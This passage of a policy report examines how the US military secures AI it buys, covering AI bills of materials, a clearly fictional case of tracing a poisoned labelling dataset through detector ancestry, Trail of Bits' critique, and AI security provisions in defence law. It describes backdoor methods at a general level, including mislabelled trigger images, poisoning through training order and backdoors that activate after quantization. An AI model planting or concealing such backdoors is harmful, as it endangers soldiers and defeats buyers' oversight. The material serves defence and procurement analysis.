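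Suppliers had good reasons to resist the proposal. An SBOM mostly names libraries that anyone can download, so a rival who reads it learns little about how to write the product. The rival would learn much more from a list of datasets, settings and training steps. An enemy who stole that list could also learn which public dataset to poison, or which public model to use to develop disguises that might fool the Army's model too.

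A complete list also doesn't show that a model is safe. A supplier could document every image honestly and still deliver a poor detector, so a company could reasonably ask why it should disclose its methods if the Army still couldn't use the list to answer its main question.

Both sides treated the AI-BOM as a single package, although its parts differ greatly in sensitivity and usefulness. Tracing a poisoned dataset requires the names, versions and origins of datasets and base models. The Army could have kept these and dropped hyperparameters and architecture details, which aren't needed for tracing and are among the things a supplier would most want to protect.

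### The summary card and the Army's own tests

Instead, Bang told reporters in April 2024 that the Army would ask for an "AI summary card". He compared it to a baseball card, with a few statistics about the algorithm and a note of its intended use, according to C4ISRNET's *Army may swap AI bill of materials for simpler baseball cards* (2024). Breaking Defense's *‘AI-BOM’ bombs* quotes him saying the card was less detailed and less threatening to companies' intellectual property.

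The Army planned to make up for the missing detail by doing more checking itself. Linchpin would provide a secure environment in which the Army could test outside models and retrain them on military data. Bang reasoned that poisoned data and trojans are easier to keep out of a model developed in an environment the Army controls. That is true of a model the Army trains from scratch, but the argument is weaker for one that arrives already trained, because a backdoor can survive further training on clean images, as the experiments on road-sign detectors showed.

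Two Breaking Defense articles covered the Army's later work on AI security. *DefendAI* (2024) reported in May that the Army wanted industry's help with a "layered defense framework" for AI, and *Break and counter* (2024) reported in August on new work to test AI and defend against an enemy's. The framework matches the protection to what is at stake. U.S. Army's *The Calculus of Caution* compares excessive protection to putting a bank vault's lock on a piggy bank, which would waste money, and recommends the fewest safeguards that reduce the risk to a reasonable level. By that logic, a program office could have asked for a full AI-BOM for a truck's pedestrian detector and only a card for software that sorts maintenance records.

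There is no public sign that the Army ever settled the card's format or required one in a contract. Linchpin still had its name in October 2025, when Brigadier General Kevin Chaney, the new head of the office that runs it, said the Army would probably rename it "AI and ML tools". Minadeo (2025), in *Project Linchpin undergoing revamp, name change to match NGC2 advances*, reports that the Army was bringing it under its next-generation command network. Chaney did not expect the Army to abandon the work. A November 2025 profile, European Security & Defence's *The Pentagon's new Project Linchpin* (2025), still lists SBOMs and data tracking among Linchpin's aims, but mentions neither the AI-BOM nor the card.

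The same profile gives reasons to doubt that the Army can do the testing itself. Alan Shark of George Mason University told the magazine that the Army had too few staff with the necessary skills and relied heavily on contractors, and that its sensor data was often unlabelled or scattered among separate systems. If he is right, the Army gave up information from its suppliers in favour of testing that it would struggle to do without their help.

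### Tracing one poisoned dataset

A made-up record for the supply truck's object detector shows what the Army gave up. The model, datasets and suppliers are all fictional.

| Part of the record | Entry |
|---|---|
| Model | TrackView 3.2, with the hash of the file the supplier delivered |
| Base model | OpenScene 1, from a public repository, with its hash |
| Base model's data | StreetSet 4, with its hash |
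| Further training data | The supplier's own driving images, version 5; RoughRoad 2, bought from a data company; a hash for each |
| Labelling | Done by the supplier's staff for its own images and by the data company for RoughRoad |
| Training code | The exact version in the supplier's repository, with its hash |
| Conversion | Weights rounded to 8-bit numbers to suit the truck's processor |
| Tests | Accuracy on 12,000 images kept out of training, by weather and type of object; results with altered objects |

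A year after delivery, the data company discovers that one of its labellers tampered with 300 images in RoughRoad 2. Each image showed a soldier beside a blue fuel can, and the labeller removed the soldier's label. A detector that learned this pattern might fail to detect anyone standing next to a blue can. The previous version, RoughRoad 1, does not contain the tampered labels.

The program office searches for RoughRoad 2, by name and by hash, in the records of every detector in service. It then searches for any dataset or base model derived from RoughRoad 2.

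| Model in service | What its full record shows | What the office can conclude |
|---|---|---|
| Truck detector 3.2 | Trained on RoughRoad 2 | Exposed |
| Truck detector 3.1, on older trucks | Trained on RoughRoad 1 | Not exposed to the tampered images |
| Scout drone's detector | Started from a base model trained on RoughRoad 2 | Exposed through its base model |
| Casualty robot's detector | Trained on AllTerrain, a collection that includes RoughRoad 2 | Exposed through a derived dataset |
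| Patrol boat's detector | Base model's training data marked "unknown" | Cannot be cleared |

The office can restrict the three exposed models at once, question the boat's supplier and keep the older trucks running. An AI-BOM describes only the model, so the office still needs its own list of which vehicles carry each model.

With summary cards that gave only statistics and intended use, the office could identify none of the three. It would have to write to every supplier and, while it waited, either stop all five kinds of vehicle or keep using the exposed ones. If the cards also named each model's main dataset, the office would still miss the drone and the robot, whose suppliers never bought RoughRoad themselves. If the cards left out version numbers, it would also flag the older trucks unnecessarily.

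Hashes alone wouldn't have found everything either. Whoever compiled AllTerrain probably resized the RoughRoad images or mixed them with others, so AllTerrain's hash wouldn't match RoughRoad's. The office found the robot only because the robot's record listed the datasets AllTerrain came from.

Training on the 300 images doesn't prove that a model has a backdoor, since they may have been too few to create one. But the office now has three models to examine instead of hundreds, and its testers no longer have to guess the trigger. They can put a dummy soldier next to a blue fuel can and see whether the truck stops.

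All of this assumes that somebody discovers and announces the tampering, and that the suppliers kept honest records. A supplier that planted a backdoor could leave the poisoned images off the list.

### What Trail of Bits thought was missing

The security company Trail of Bits, which also makes SBOM tools, responded to the Army's request for advice on producing AI-BOMs automatically. Other companies worried about disclosing too much, but Brown, Travers and Khlaaf supported the idea in *Trail of Bits's Response to PEO IEW&S Automated AIBOM RFI* and wanted AI-BOMs to cover more.

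They pointed out that the Army's proposal left out hardware. The graphics processors that run many models can have their own weaknesses, such as leaking data. For the truck, a separate hardware bill of materials would add the processor and its firmware to the record.

The proposal also failed to cover models that a supplier uses through an outside service. If TrackView's supplier had sent its driving images to a company whose AI model labelled them, the supplier would never have held the model's weights and so couldn't have hashed them. The company could also have replaced the model without telling anyone. At most, the supplier could have recorded the service's name, the advertised model version and the dates of use.

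An AI-BOM can't link a prediction to the model that made it, either. If a truck with one detector for daylight and another for its thermal camera hits a soldier, the AI-BOM lists both detectors but doesn't show which one reported a clear road, so that information has to come from the truck's log. A builder could have the truck log the model's hash with every detection, which would take little space and would let investigators connect the accident to the right training record.

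Some attacks leave the bill of materials unchanged. Brown and colleagues cite research in which an attacker poisons a model by controlling only the order of its training images, so every dataset would still have the correct name and hash. They also warn that attackers can exploit the conversion of a model to lower-precision numbers, a step TrackView goes through before it reaches the truck. Testing only the supplier's original model could miss a backdoor that takes effect after conversion, so the office should also test the converted file and record its hash.

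Their most serious practical objection is that a buyer who receives the list would have no good way to check it for known vulnerabilities. SBOM scanners use public catalogues for this, but Brown and colleagues found no suitable equivalent for models and data, only collections of incidents that lacked a firm definition of an AI vulnerability. In the RoughRoad case, the data company would have had no obvious place to publish its warning in a form that the Army's software could search.

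They also considered it prohibitively expensive to write an AI-BOM by hand for anything but a trivial system, partly because much of the information belongs to other companies. They estimated that developing automatic tools would cost $2 million to $4 million, and that a database of weaknesses would cost about the same. These are small sums for the US defence department, comparable to the contract worth up to $2 million that Linchpin had already awarded to Booz Allen Hamilton and Red Hat for early research.

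### Standards and guidance in 2026

Suppliers can now write these records in either of the two main SBOM formats, SPDX and CycloneDX, which can both describe models, datasets and where they came from. There is less agreement about what a record must contain.

In May 2026, the G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026) published its minimum elements for an AI-BOM, which it calls an "SBOM for AI". CISA and its counterparts in the other G7 countries drew up 50 elements to supplement the ordinary SBOM, in seven groups covering the record itself, the whole system, models, datasets, infrastructure, security and performance. The guidance addresses two of Trail of Bits' complaints by including a link to a hardware bill of materials and the outside services a system uses, but it still has no element that connects a prediction to a model.

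For the RoughRoad search, the most useful elements are the dataset's hash, its origin, the datasets it came from and the model's ancestry. The guidance puts the ancestry in a general description of the model, along with the model's abilities and limitations. Two suppliers could both follow the guidance and write this description so differently that a search program would find one drone's base model and miss another's.

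The working group states that the elements in its guidance "are not mandatory". Friedman and Leiserson (2026) argue in *Driving AI Transparency* that such a document can't serve as a minimum. Friedman led the US government's work on SBOMs for years, and the two want a similar process for AI, in which suppliers and buyers agree on a short list of elements. Their proposed starting point gives ancestry its own field for both models and datasets, and keeps fields for information that suppliers often can't or won't provide. Many of the largest commercial models have secret training data, and in those cases the record should state that the origin is unknown, as the patrol boat's did.

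Friedman and Leiserson also suggest a compromise that might have saved the Army's proposal. The contractor would keep a full inventory of software, models and datasets but wouldn't have to hand it over. When a new risk was discovered, the contractor would have to check the inventory promptly and tell the buyer whether its products were affected. TrackView's supplier could then have answered the RoughRoad question in a day without revealing what went into TrackView.

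The arrangement relies on the supplier's word, and Friedman and Leiserson regard it as a step towards requiring the AI-BOM itself, because buyers ultimately need to have the information themselves. An army has another reason not to rely on a promise, since its trucks may outlast the supplier. A program office could have the supplier deposit the inventory with a neutral third party, which would release it if the company closed or failed to answer. Trade secrecy is a weaker excuse for keeping no records than for refusing to share them. Friedman and Leiserson know of more than one major contractor that says it already makes AI-BOMs for internal use, partly because it expects the government to require them.

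### Whether the July 2026 order reaches models and data

On 20 July 2026, President Trump signed *Securing America’s Defense Supply Chains and Ensuring Domestic Acquisition of Critical Materials* (2026), an order that will require defence contractors to submit a "complete indentured Bill of Materials". An indentured list is arranged by level to show which part belongs to which assembly. This one must trace all components, parts, equipment, software and materials back to the origin of the raw materials. SecurityWeek notes that this bill of materials is much broader than an SBOM and could connect software and firmware to the physical parts they run on.

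The order does not mention trained models, weights or training data. It refers to artificial intelligence only as a tool the department may use to map weak points in its supply chains. It mainly concerns physical materials from hostile countries, and the phrase "back to the origin of raw materials" has a clear meaning for the magnet in a truck's steering motor but not for a neural network.

A model could still count as software. The truck can't detect obstacles without its weights file, and the contractor delivers that file with the rest of the program. CISA argued in 2023 that AI is software and that SBOMs should therefore include models and the data they depend on, and Friedman and Leiserson agree. Training data is harder to count as software, because RoughRoad's images never leave the supplier's computers. A contractor could list TrackView 3.2 as one item of software, name its maker and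 plausibly claim to have complied.

The order's rules on vetting suppliers may reach further than its bill of materials. They cover companies at every level of the supply chain that provide essential "software, or services", and contractors will have to check these companies for foreign ownership or control, among other risks. The department could apply the rules to the company that labelled RoughRoad or to one that hosts a model. Vetting might reveal that a hostile state controlled the data company, but it wouldn't show which models were trained on the company's images.

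Another weakness is that the bill of materials can go out of date. The order defines it as information collected during design, development and initial fielding. A truck's steering motor may stay the same for years after fielding, but the detector's supplier may retrain it every few months with new data. Unless the department requires a new list with each model, the list on file will soon describe a detector that the truck no longer uses.

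Suppliers will probably also fear being copied, as they have before. The order allows the department to share a bill of materials with other contractors that advise it, provided they protect the information. A small AI company might reasonably worry that one of those advisers is also a competitor.

Most of these duties don't yet apply because the department first has to turn them into policy, regulations and contract clauses (Sopcisak, Leibham and colleagues, 2026, *President Trump Signs Executive Order on Defense Supply Chains, Critical Materials*). The policy is due by mid-January 2027 and the regulations within 90 days of its completion. The department will also set a standard format for the bill of materials, and could settle the question by adding fields for each model's hash, base model and datasets. Congress has dealt with AI more directly in Section 1513 of the defence law for fiscal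 year 2026.

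## The US defence law of fiscal year 2026 and its AI security requirements

Each year the US Congress passes a National Defense Authorization Act, which sets defence policy and authorises spending. The act for fiscal year 2026 became law on 18 December 2025. Section 1513 requires the US defence department to write security requirements for the AI it buys and put them into contracts. Section 1512 concerns the department's own practices, and Section 1533 creates a team to assess AI models. A year later, the department has still not issued the contract requirements.

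### What Section 1513 covers

Section 1513 calls for a framework of cybersecurity and physical security standards. The full text is in the AGORA archive of AI laws (*FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513*, 2025). The framework must cover "all relevant aspects" of AI security, including supply-chain risks (such as counterfeit parts and data poisoning), adversarial tampering, and the theft or accidental exposure of AI systems and data. It must also cover insider threats, staff training, continuous monitoring and incident reporting.

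The law defines the covered technology as any AI system the department acquires and every component involved in developing and deploying it. It lists source code, model weights, details of the methods and algorithms, the data used in development, and the software used to evaluate whether the system is trustworthy. A truck detector's weights and training images are therefore both covered, whereas the July 2026 order on bills of materials mentions neither. Including the evaluation software makes sense because an attacker who altered it could make a poisoned detector appear to pass its tests.

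The requirements will apply only to "covered entities", which have a contract or other agreement with the department to develop, deploy, store or host such AI. In the earlier example of a poisoned dataset, the data company that sold the RoughRoad images dealt only with the detector's supplier, so the requirements would apply to it only if the department made contractors pass them down to their own suppliers, as it already does with its main cybersecurity clause.

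Adversarial tampering is the closest to evasion of the risks that Congress listed. *CMMC for AI?* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Crowell, describes tampering as deliberately compromising hardware, software, data or processes. An enemy who drapes a patterned net over a tank to deceive a drone compromises none of these in the drone. The list isn't exhaustive, so the department could still include evasion, but Congress did not clearly tell it to.

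Security must be proportional to the harm that theft or tampering would cause. The department must also give priority to the most capable AI systems, which are likely to interest skilled attackers. The strictest requirements should offer protection similar to that of national security systems, the legal category for government computers used in intelligence, military command and weapons. Giving priority to capability suits a large general-purpose model better than a truck's object detector. Few attackers would steal the detector for its abilities, but one who tampered with it could kill a soldier.

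### How the framework would reach a contractor

The framework alone doesn't bind suppliers. The department must also amend the Defense Federal Acquisition Regulation Supplement (DFARS), the rules that put obligations into US defence contracts, or "take other similar action". Contracting officers would then include the new clause in contracts, and companies that signed those contracts would have to comply with it.

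The option of "other similar action" matters for autonomous vehicles because the Army used other transaction agreements to hire three companies to put autonomy software on its Infantry Squad Vehicles. These flexible agreements mostly fall outside DFARS, so the department would have to write the AI requirements into them separately.

As far as feasible, the framework must draw on existing NIST security guides and extend the department's existing schemes. The law names one of these schemes, the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC), which checks whether defence contractors protect sensitive government information on their computers, for example by limiting who can log in. Contractors already know CMMC, so extending it could be easier than creating a new scheme. But a supplier could pass every CMMC check and still train a detector on poisoned images that it had bought in good faith,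 so assessors would need new tests and some knowledge of machine learning.

Congress set no deadline for the framework or the contract clause. It asked only for a status report within 180 days, by 16 June 2026, and for the framework to contain its own timetable. Crowell points out that CMMC began with a provision in the defence law for fiscal year 2020, and its first requirements entered contracts in November 2025. If the AI clause takes as long, it would enter contracts in late 2031.

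### What Sections 1512 and 1533 add

Section 1512 required a department-wide policy on AI security by the same day in June. According to AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1512* (2025), the policy must address several attacks not named in Section 1513. These include model serialization attacks, in which a model file carries hostile code, and prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in material that a model reads, such as the printed signs that misled a robot car. The policy must also set standards for testing, auditing and monitoring AI systems.

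This policy governs the department, so it affects suppliers indirectly. For instance, a program office might refuse models in the risky pickle format. The Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026) lists counterfeit parts and data poisoning under Section 1512, but the statute names them in Section 1513.

Section 1512 also required a review of how well the department secures its AI. The resulting report to Congress had to identify gaps, assess the risks of unauthorised AI software and consider commercial tools that protect models while they run.

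Section 1533 requires a team led by the department's chief AI officer to write a standard framework for assessing whether a model is good enough to use (AGORA, *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1533*, 2025). The framework must include performance standards, testing procedures, security requirements and rules for documenting how developers built a model. The table lists the deadlines in all three sections.

| Deadline | What the department has to do | Section |
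|---|---|---|
| 1 June 2026 | Set up the assessment team | 1533 |
| 16 June 2026 | Develop and implement the AI security policy | 1512 |
| 16 June 2026 | Send Congress a status report on the security framework | 1513 |
| 31 August 2026 | Report on its review of current practices | 1512 |
| 1 January 2027 | Choose organisations to lead on particular uses of AI | 1533 |
| 1 June 2027 | Finish the assessment framework | 1533 |
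| 1 January 2028 | Finish assessing all major AI systems | 1533 |
| None | Finish the security framework and the contract clause | 1513 |

A system counts as "major" only if it has at least 500 users in the department each year, supports military operations or other departmental functions, and is tied to an information system whose compromise would do serious harm. A target-recognition model used by 60 specialist drone operators would not qualify, however dangerous its mistakes. The 500-user threshold makes more sense for an office chatbot than for a weapon or a vehicle, and it is unclear who counts as the user of a driverless supply truck. The team may apply its framework to smaller systems, but the law doesn't require it to assess them.

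### What one drone supplier has to do

Larkfield, a fictional company, has 40 employees and a $5 million Army contract for a model that marks armoured vehicles in a small drone's camera images. Larkfield downloaded a pretrained model and trained it further on two sets of images. The Army supplied one set and marked it as controlled unclassified information, which is sensitive but not secret. Larkfield bought the other from a data company.

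DFARS clause 252.204-7012 already requires Larkfield to protect the Army's images by following NIST SP 800-171, and to report cyber incidents. If Larkfield falsely claims to comply, it could lose the contract or face a claim for defrauding the government.

It also has to check who made its base model and any AI tool that labels its images. WilmerHale's *What the NDAA Means for AI and Cybersecurity* explains that Section 1532 bars the department and its contractors from using AI from China, Russia, Iran or North Korea, with exceptions for purposes such as research. The ban names the Chinese company DeepSeek. Like other checks on nationality, the ban can't rule out a backdoor.

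| What the Army might want from Larkfield | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Protect the Army's images | The existing DFARS clause requires it |
| Use no AI from the four banned countries | Section 1532 requires it |
| Have an outside assessor check its computers | The department suspended this in July |
| Protect the model's weights from theft | Existing rules apply if the weights count as controlled information; otherwise this waits for the Section 1513 clause |
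| Check the purchased images for poisoning | This waits for the Section 1513 clause |
| Document how it built the model | This waits for the Section 1533 framework and a contract that applies it |
| Show a stated level of resistance to evasion | No section requires it |

The weights are partly a product of the Army's images but contain no recognisable picture, so Larkfield and the Army could disagree about whether the existing clause protects them. The clause may not protect the purchased images at all, although an attacker could use them to plant a backdoor.

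Another part of the act, Section 6601, may give Larkfield some help. It requires the National Security Agency to write guidance on defending AI and its supply chain against theft and sabotage by foreign states, and to share it with private companies. The guidance could reach Larkfield before any contract clause does, but the company would be free to ignore it.

None of these sections specifies how well Larkfield's model must resist a disguise. The Army could, for example, give a red team a copy of the model and two weeks to prepare patterned nets, then require the drone to recognise the covered vehicle at some point during its approach in at least 95% of flights. Congress had good reasons not to put such a figure in a statute, because the right one depends on the drone's job and attacks change faster than laws. But it could have told the department to set a figure for each system. For now,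 each program office decides whether to write a requirement into its own contract.

Section 1507 of the act does protect some red teams that could run such a test. The department can't eliminate certain teams that support operational testing unless it first gives Congress a formal certification.

### The halt to CMMC

The first phase of CMMC began on 10 November 2025 and lets contractors assess themselves. In the second phase, due to start a year later, many companies would have needed a certificate from an approved private assessor to win a contract. On 13 July 2026, the Department of War's *Forging the Arsenal of Freedom* (2026) suspended that phase and ordered a 60-day review of the whole scheme. Self-assessment and the duty to protect government information remain.

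According to Pillsbury's *DoD CMMC Phase II* (2026), program managers may now ask only for self-assessments, and agencies must remove outside assessments from existing solicitations and contracts. The department will still carry out some assessments itself.

The department blamed the postponement on costs that were driving small companies out of defence work. Chief information officer Kirsten Davies also explained in the Department of War's *War Department Changes Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification Requirements* (2026) that too few assessors were available to meet the November deadline. Law360's *DOD's Cybersecurity Program Halt Reveals Compliance Gaps* suggests that the department also acted because businesses were struggling to meet the standards already in force. If so, many of its suppliers would have failed the outside check that it postponed.

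Contractors sent more than 1,100 responses to the review, and over half supported the pause, according to SC Media's *Pentagon weighs CMMC reforms after industry feedback* (2026). Their support is unsurprising, since many respondents would have had to pay for the assessments. Respondents also complained that the department marks controlled information inconsistently. Such inconsistency would make the status of Larkfield's weights even harder to settle.

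Davies wants the scheme to rely less on checks at a single point in time. This criticism applies even more to AI, because an assessment, like a bill of materials, goes out of date once the supplier retrains its model.

CMMC's future was still unsettled at the end of the year. Federal News Network's *RFI offers path forward for DoD with CMMC* (2026) reported in late October that the review's task force had outlined several short- and medium-term steps. *Cyber auditor sues Pentagon over pause on CMMC audit requirements* (DiMolfetta, Wilkers and colleagues, 2026) reported that a Florida assessment company sued over the pause in December, arguing that the department had bypassed public rulemaking.

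The halt doesn't cancel Section 1513, and the department can extend its other security schemes instead of CMMC. But the officials writing the AI framework don't know what CMMC will look like when they finish. Even if they write good requirements for training data, there may be nobody outside the supplier to check that it meets them.

### Overdue reports and new proposals

There is no public sign that the department delivered the June status report or the August review. It may have sent them privately, because the law requires it to report to congressional committees but not to publish. But suppliers can't prepare from unpublished reports, so companies like Larkfield still have little idea what the framework will require.

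President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June. *The Pentagon is cutting red tape*, an opinion column in the Washington Examiner, describes it as promoting the use of AI in cyber defence while rejecting a licensing regime for AI development. On that description, the order doesn't conflict with Section 1513, which sets conditions for selling to the department but lets companies develop AI without meeting them. But the order suggests that the White House would prefer light requirements.

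Congress is also working on the defence law for fiscal year 2027. The House passed its bill on 22 July, and the Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released a negotiated text on 8 December. According to Aviation Week's *NDAA Proposal Authorizes $1.15T Top Line, Differences Remain* (2026), both chambers published versions that day and some differences remained, so the bill was not yet law. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) would authorize multi-year purchases of infantry squad vehicles. The Army could therefore commit to years of deliveries before an AI security clause exists for the software it adds to these vehicles.

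An earlier subcommittee draft from the House Armed Services Committee proposed a program for reporting AI incidents and vulnerabilities. The data company in the RoughRoad example could have sent its warning to such a program. The same draft proposed a framework for rapidly deploying AI models as Section 1512, which is easy to confuse with the 2026 provision. Subcommittee proposals often change or disappear before a bill becomes law.

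Senators Jim Banks and Kirsten Gillibrand have proposed more specific duties in a separate bill. *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight* (Vincent, 2026) reports that large AI contractors would have to tell the department who can access their model weights and how they protect those weights. They would also have to report national security incidents, such as stolen weights, within 72 hours and serious vulnerabilities within seven days. The bill covers companies with AI deals worth at least $100 million, so it would not apply to Larkfield, but it might apply to a large company that supplied a general-purpose model for choosing a vehicle's actions.

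### The dispute over cost

Section 1513 directs the department to weigh the security benefits against the drawbacks of slowing AI development. It also calls for requirements narrowly tailored to what each company does, so a firm that only stores a model shouldn't have to follow rules written for one that trains it.

Contractors who fear another expensive scheme can point to CMMC. The department estimated in its rule that outside assessments would affect about 76,000 businesses and cost each between $104,670 and $117,768, or roughly $8 billion to $9 billion in total for one round. Troutman (2026) cites a much higher Small Business Administration estimate of up to about $593,800 for a small firm, which may include the work needed to meet the standard as well as the assessment. These estimates equal about 2% to 12% of Larkfield's $5 million contract. A proposed $50 million grant program in the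 fiscal 2027 bill would cover the full cost for fewer than 500 companies, even at the lowest estimate.

Supporters of stricter rules answer that suppliers have little reason to pay for security unless their competitors must do the same. ARI, an advocacy group that lobbied for Section 1513, argues in *Five AI policy wins in the NDAA* that procurement requirements give vendors an incentive to design security in from the start. Apollo Research's *Seven Provisions in the National Defense Authorization Act* (2025) adds that the standards could prepare the department for insiders who poison a model's training data. No contractor has to follow the framework yet, so ARI's claim that the section "closes a dangerous gap" is premature.

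Katie Arrington, a former chief information officer of the department, opposes loosening CMMC in *CMMC Works. Now let's sharpen it* (2026). In March, GAO, Congress's audit office, had also recommended keeping the rollout on track by addressing outside factors that could impede it, in *Defense Contractor Cybersecurity* (2026).

The two sides would disagree less if they discussed particular requirements. CMMC is expensive partly because it covers a whole company's computers and working practices. Larkfield would spend very little on keeping records of its training datasets. A red-team trial with real vehicles would cost far more, but the Army could pay for it once and use the results to compare competing models. The department could require records from every supplier and reserve trials for models whose errors might kill someone.

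The department can measure a rule's costs by counting invoices and delayed deliveries, but the losses it would prevent will be harder to estimate because no backdoor attacks on military vehicles are publicly known. A calculation based only on known losses would favour weak requirements. The department could instead ask red teams how often they succeed against a model with and without a proposed safeguard, and what each success would do to a mission.

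The UK Ministry of Defence has relied on internal policy instead of a statute. Its JSP 936, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence*, issued in November 2024, directs the ministry's staff on how to develop, buy and use AI throughout a system's life. It makes named senior officers responsible for AI in their organisations and requires teams to assess risks before and during use. The ministry could apply these instructions without waiting for new procurement regulations, but they bind a supplier only if its contract includes them. JSP 936 also leaves each project to choose its tests and pass marks, so a British equivalent of Larkfield would have to check its contract for how well its model must resist a disguise.

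## Buying and updating autonomous systems at speed

The US Department of War is buying small attack drones while suppliers wait for the AI security rules that Congress ordered. It intends to buy more than 200,000 by 2027 through its Drone Dominance Program. The program has four main rounds, each built around a competition called a Gauntlet, in which troops fly the suppliers' drones. The first Gauntlet, in February 2026, led to orders for about 30,000 drones. *Pentagon unveils top performers in latest 'Gauntlet' for Drone Dominance Program* (Harper, 2026) reported in September that the department plans to buy about 60,000 from the winners of the second.

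### How the competitions choose a drone

S2MARTS's *Request for Solutions in support of Drone Dominance Program* (2026), the official invitation to the second round, fixed the prices in advance. The department would pay $4,500 for a long-range drone, $3,500 for one that fights inside buildings and trenches, and $3,250 for each munition. Suppliers had to get through four stages:

1. They sent in an application of forms, photographs and certificates, which officials checked without ranking the designs.
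2. Their own pilots flew the drones at a qualifying event.
3. The best suppliers received a paid order for 120 drones, due two weeks before the Gauntlet. A supplier that missed the deadline would lose both its place and its payment.
4. Troops flew the drones at the Gauntlet, on missions that the suppliers had not fully seen in advance and with radio and satellite signals disrupted.

About five suppliers for each mission type would then receive orders for 4,000 to 8,000 drones. The department pays 20% less for drones that arrive more than five months after the order.

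In the second Gauntlet, troops flew 1,858 sorties with 23 types of drone. All 11 long-range types reached 15 kilometres, whereas only 24% of the drones in the first Gauntlet had reached 10. The comparison favours the second group, because the qualifying event had already removed any long-range drone that couldn't fly 10 kilometres. Deliveries have been harder to speed up. *DOW Accepts 1st Batch of UAS, Advances Drone Dominance Program Gauntlet II* (Edwards, 2026) reported in June that the department had accepted a first batch and shipped nearly 2,000 more drones to the services. By August, component shortages were slowing deliveries from the first Gauntlet's winners, according to *Component Shortages Slow FPV Deliveries From Drone Dominance Gauntlet 1 Winners* (Roblin, 2026).

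Flying complete drones with military operators is a much better test than scoring a detector on stored images. But 1,858 sorties among 23 types is only about 81 each. If a drone never failed in 81 flights, its true failure rate could still be as high as 3.6%, since

(1 − 0.036)⁸¹ ≈ 0.05

In an order of 8,000 drones, that would be nearly 290 failures. Even many more flights might not reveal a backdoor.

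Suppliers had to submit a list of parts, a form on foreign ownership and a certificate about banned telecommunications equipment. They also had to assess their own cybersecurity under CMMC, at level 1 to compete and level 2 to receive an order. S2MARTS expected later rounds to require an outside assessor, but the department suspended that requirement in July.

The invitation named automated target recognition and the ability to continue a mission after losing the radio link as features that could set a drone apart, but the required attachments included neither an SBOM nor a record of any trained model. The program therefore rewards suppliers for adding learned components without requiring a record of how they were trained.

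A drone's detector deserves the scrutiny given to a truck that carries soldiers for years, even if the drone is cheap and flies only once. All 8,000 drones in an order may carry the same model, and an enemy who finds a flaw in it could then use that flaw against every one of them. Less scrutiny is reasonable for a propeller, because a loose one ruins only one flight.

The third round, which opened on 28 September, places more emphasis on software. NSTXL's official solicitation page, *Drone Dominance*, lists a document called "Weaponized UAS Software Safety Program". Software safety usually concerns accidents, such as a munition arming too early, so a supplier could pass a safety review with a detector that an attacker can mislead.

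### What a check of origin can find

US law bans drones and components from certain sources. Section 889 of the defence law for fiscal year 2019 names five Chinese companies, including Huawei and the camera maker Hikvision. Later laws stop the Department of Defense from buying drones made in "covered" countries, mainly China, Russia, Iran and North Korea.

The Blue UAS list goes further, by naming commercial drones that the government has examined. The Defense Innovation Unit (2025), which created the list, handed it to the Defense Contract Management Agency in December 2025. Inside Unmanned Systems' *Inside the Drone Dominance Supply Chain* describes the three checks that a drone has to pass in addition to the legal bans:

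- A counterintelligence agency examines who owns and controls the manufacturer.
- One of six recognised assessors takes the drone apart and compares it with the supplier's list of parts.
- A cyber assessment covers passwords, configuration and the security of the firmware, the software built into the drone's electronics.

Taking drones apart is justified because assessors have found counterfeit parts, Chinese components and wiped chips of unknown origin, all of which someone reviewing only the paperwork could miss. The cyber assessments find about ten vulnerabilities per drone on average.

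Drone Dominance has its own, stricter schedule, which covers 13 groups of components and tightens in stages until August 2027. By then, a US entity must host and control the code for a drone's flight controller, and the government must be able to audit that code. Even the origin of hardware is difficult to establish. Evan Smith of Altana AI, which analysed suppliers for the first Gauntlet, explains in Inside Unmanned Systems' *Scaling What Works* that an American company may supply a circuit board made in a Chinese factory, so the buyer has to trace the part to the building where it was made.

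As Inside Unmanned Systems describes them, none of these checks examines a learned component's weights or training data. Larkfield, the fictional supplier in the earlier example, could install its detector on an American processor and keep its code on an American server even though nobody had checked the images it bought for poisoning. As in the dispute over foreign maintainers, a domestic origin doesn't show that code or a model is sound.

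### From a plan to permission to operate

Drone Dominance buys finished drones through prototype agreements. Most programs that mainly deliver software use the Software Acquisition Pathway. The department introduced it in 2020 because its older process suited ships and aircraft better than frequent software releases. *Is US Defense Acquisition Ready to Acquire AI-Enabled Capabilities?* (Lugo and Davis, 2026) describes the pathway's two phases.

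In the planning phase, the program office works out what users need, decides how it will judge the software's value, and writes strategies for buying, testing, securing and supporting the software. In the execution phase, developers build a first usable version, give it to users, and improve it in short cycles. The pathway has one branch for applications and another for software embedded in equipment such as a drone.

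Software also needs an authorization to operate before it can go onto defence networks. The traditional process runs roughly as follows:

1. The program office describes the system and rates the harm if an attacker read its data, altered it or shut the system down.
2. The office chooses security controls to match, such as encrypting the radio link and limiting who may load software.
3. Engineers build in the controls and document them.
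4. An assessor tests the controls and reports any that fail.
5. The authorising official weighs the remaining risk, then grants authorization, grants it with conditions or refuses.
6. The office monitors the system and reports significant changes, which may require another assessment.

The replacement process announced in September 2025 organises similar work into design, build, test, onboarding and operations. *The AI Acquisition Nexus* (Courtney, 2026), a Naval Postgraduate School symposium paper by a Navy engineering officer, reports that authorization routinely takes three to six months or longer. The Army may also need a separate assessment before software approved for an office network can run on a device in the field.

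### Whether the pathway suits AI

Lugo and Davis tested the pathway in June 2026 with two hypothetical programs. One was a targeting program that combines camera images, radar and intercepted signals to recommend targets to a human operator. The other, for comparison, was a conventional program that plans fuel-efficient flights. They took both through the planning phase and searched the department's rules and related guidance, which they list as 20 documents, for instructions on five concerns. They rated guidance "explicit" if it specified what the office should do, "partial" if it was relevant but too vague to apply consistently, and "absent" if there was none.

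| Concern | Rating for the targeting program | What the guidance leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Training data and rights to it | Partial | Minimum standards for origin, labelling and version records |
| Testing | Explicit | Little, provided the office finds the separate AI guidance |
| Cybersecurity and traceability | Partial | A record linking each release to its data, weights and settings |
| Support after delivery | Partial | When to retrain, and when a new model needs fresh authorization |
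| Human oversight | Partial | A required plan or review to confirm that people can intervene |

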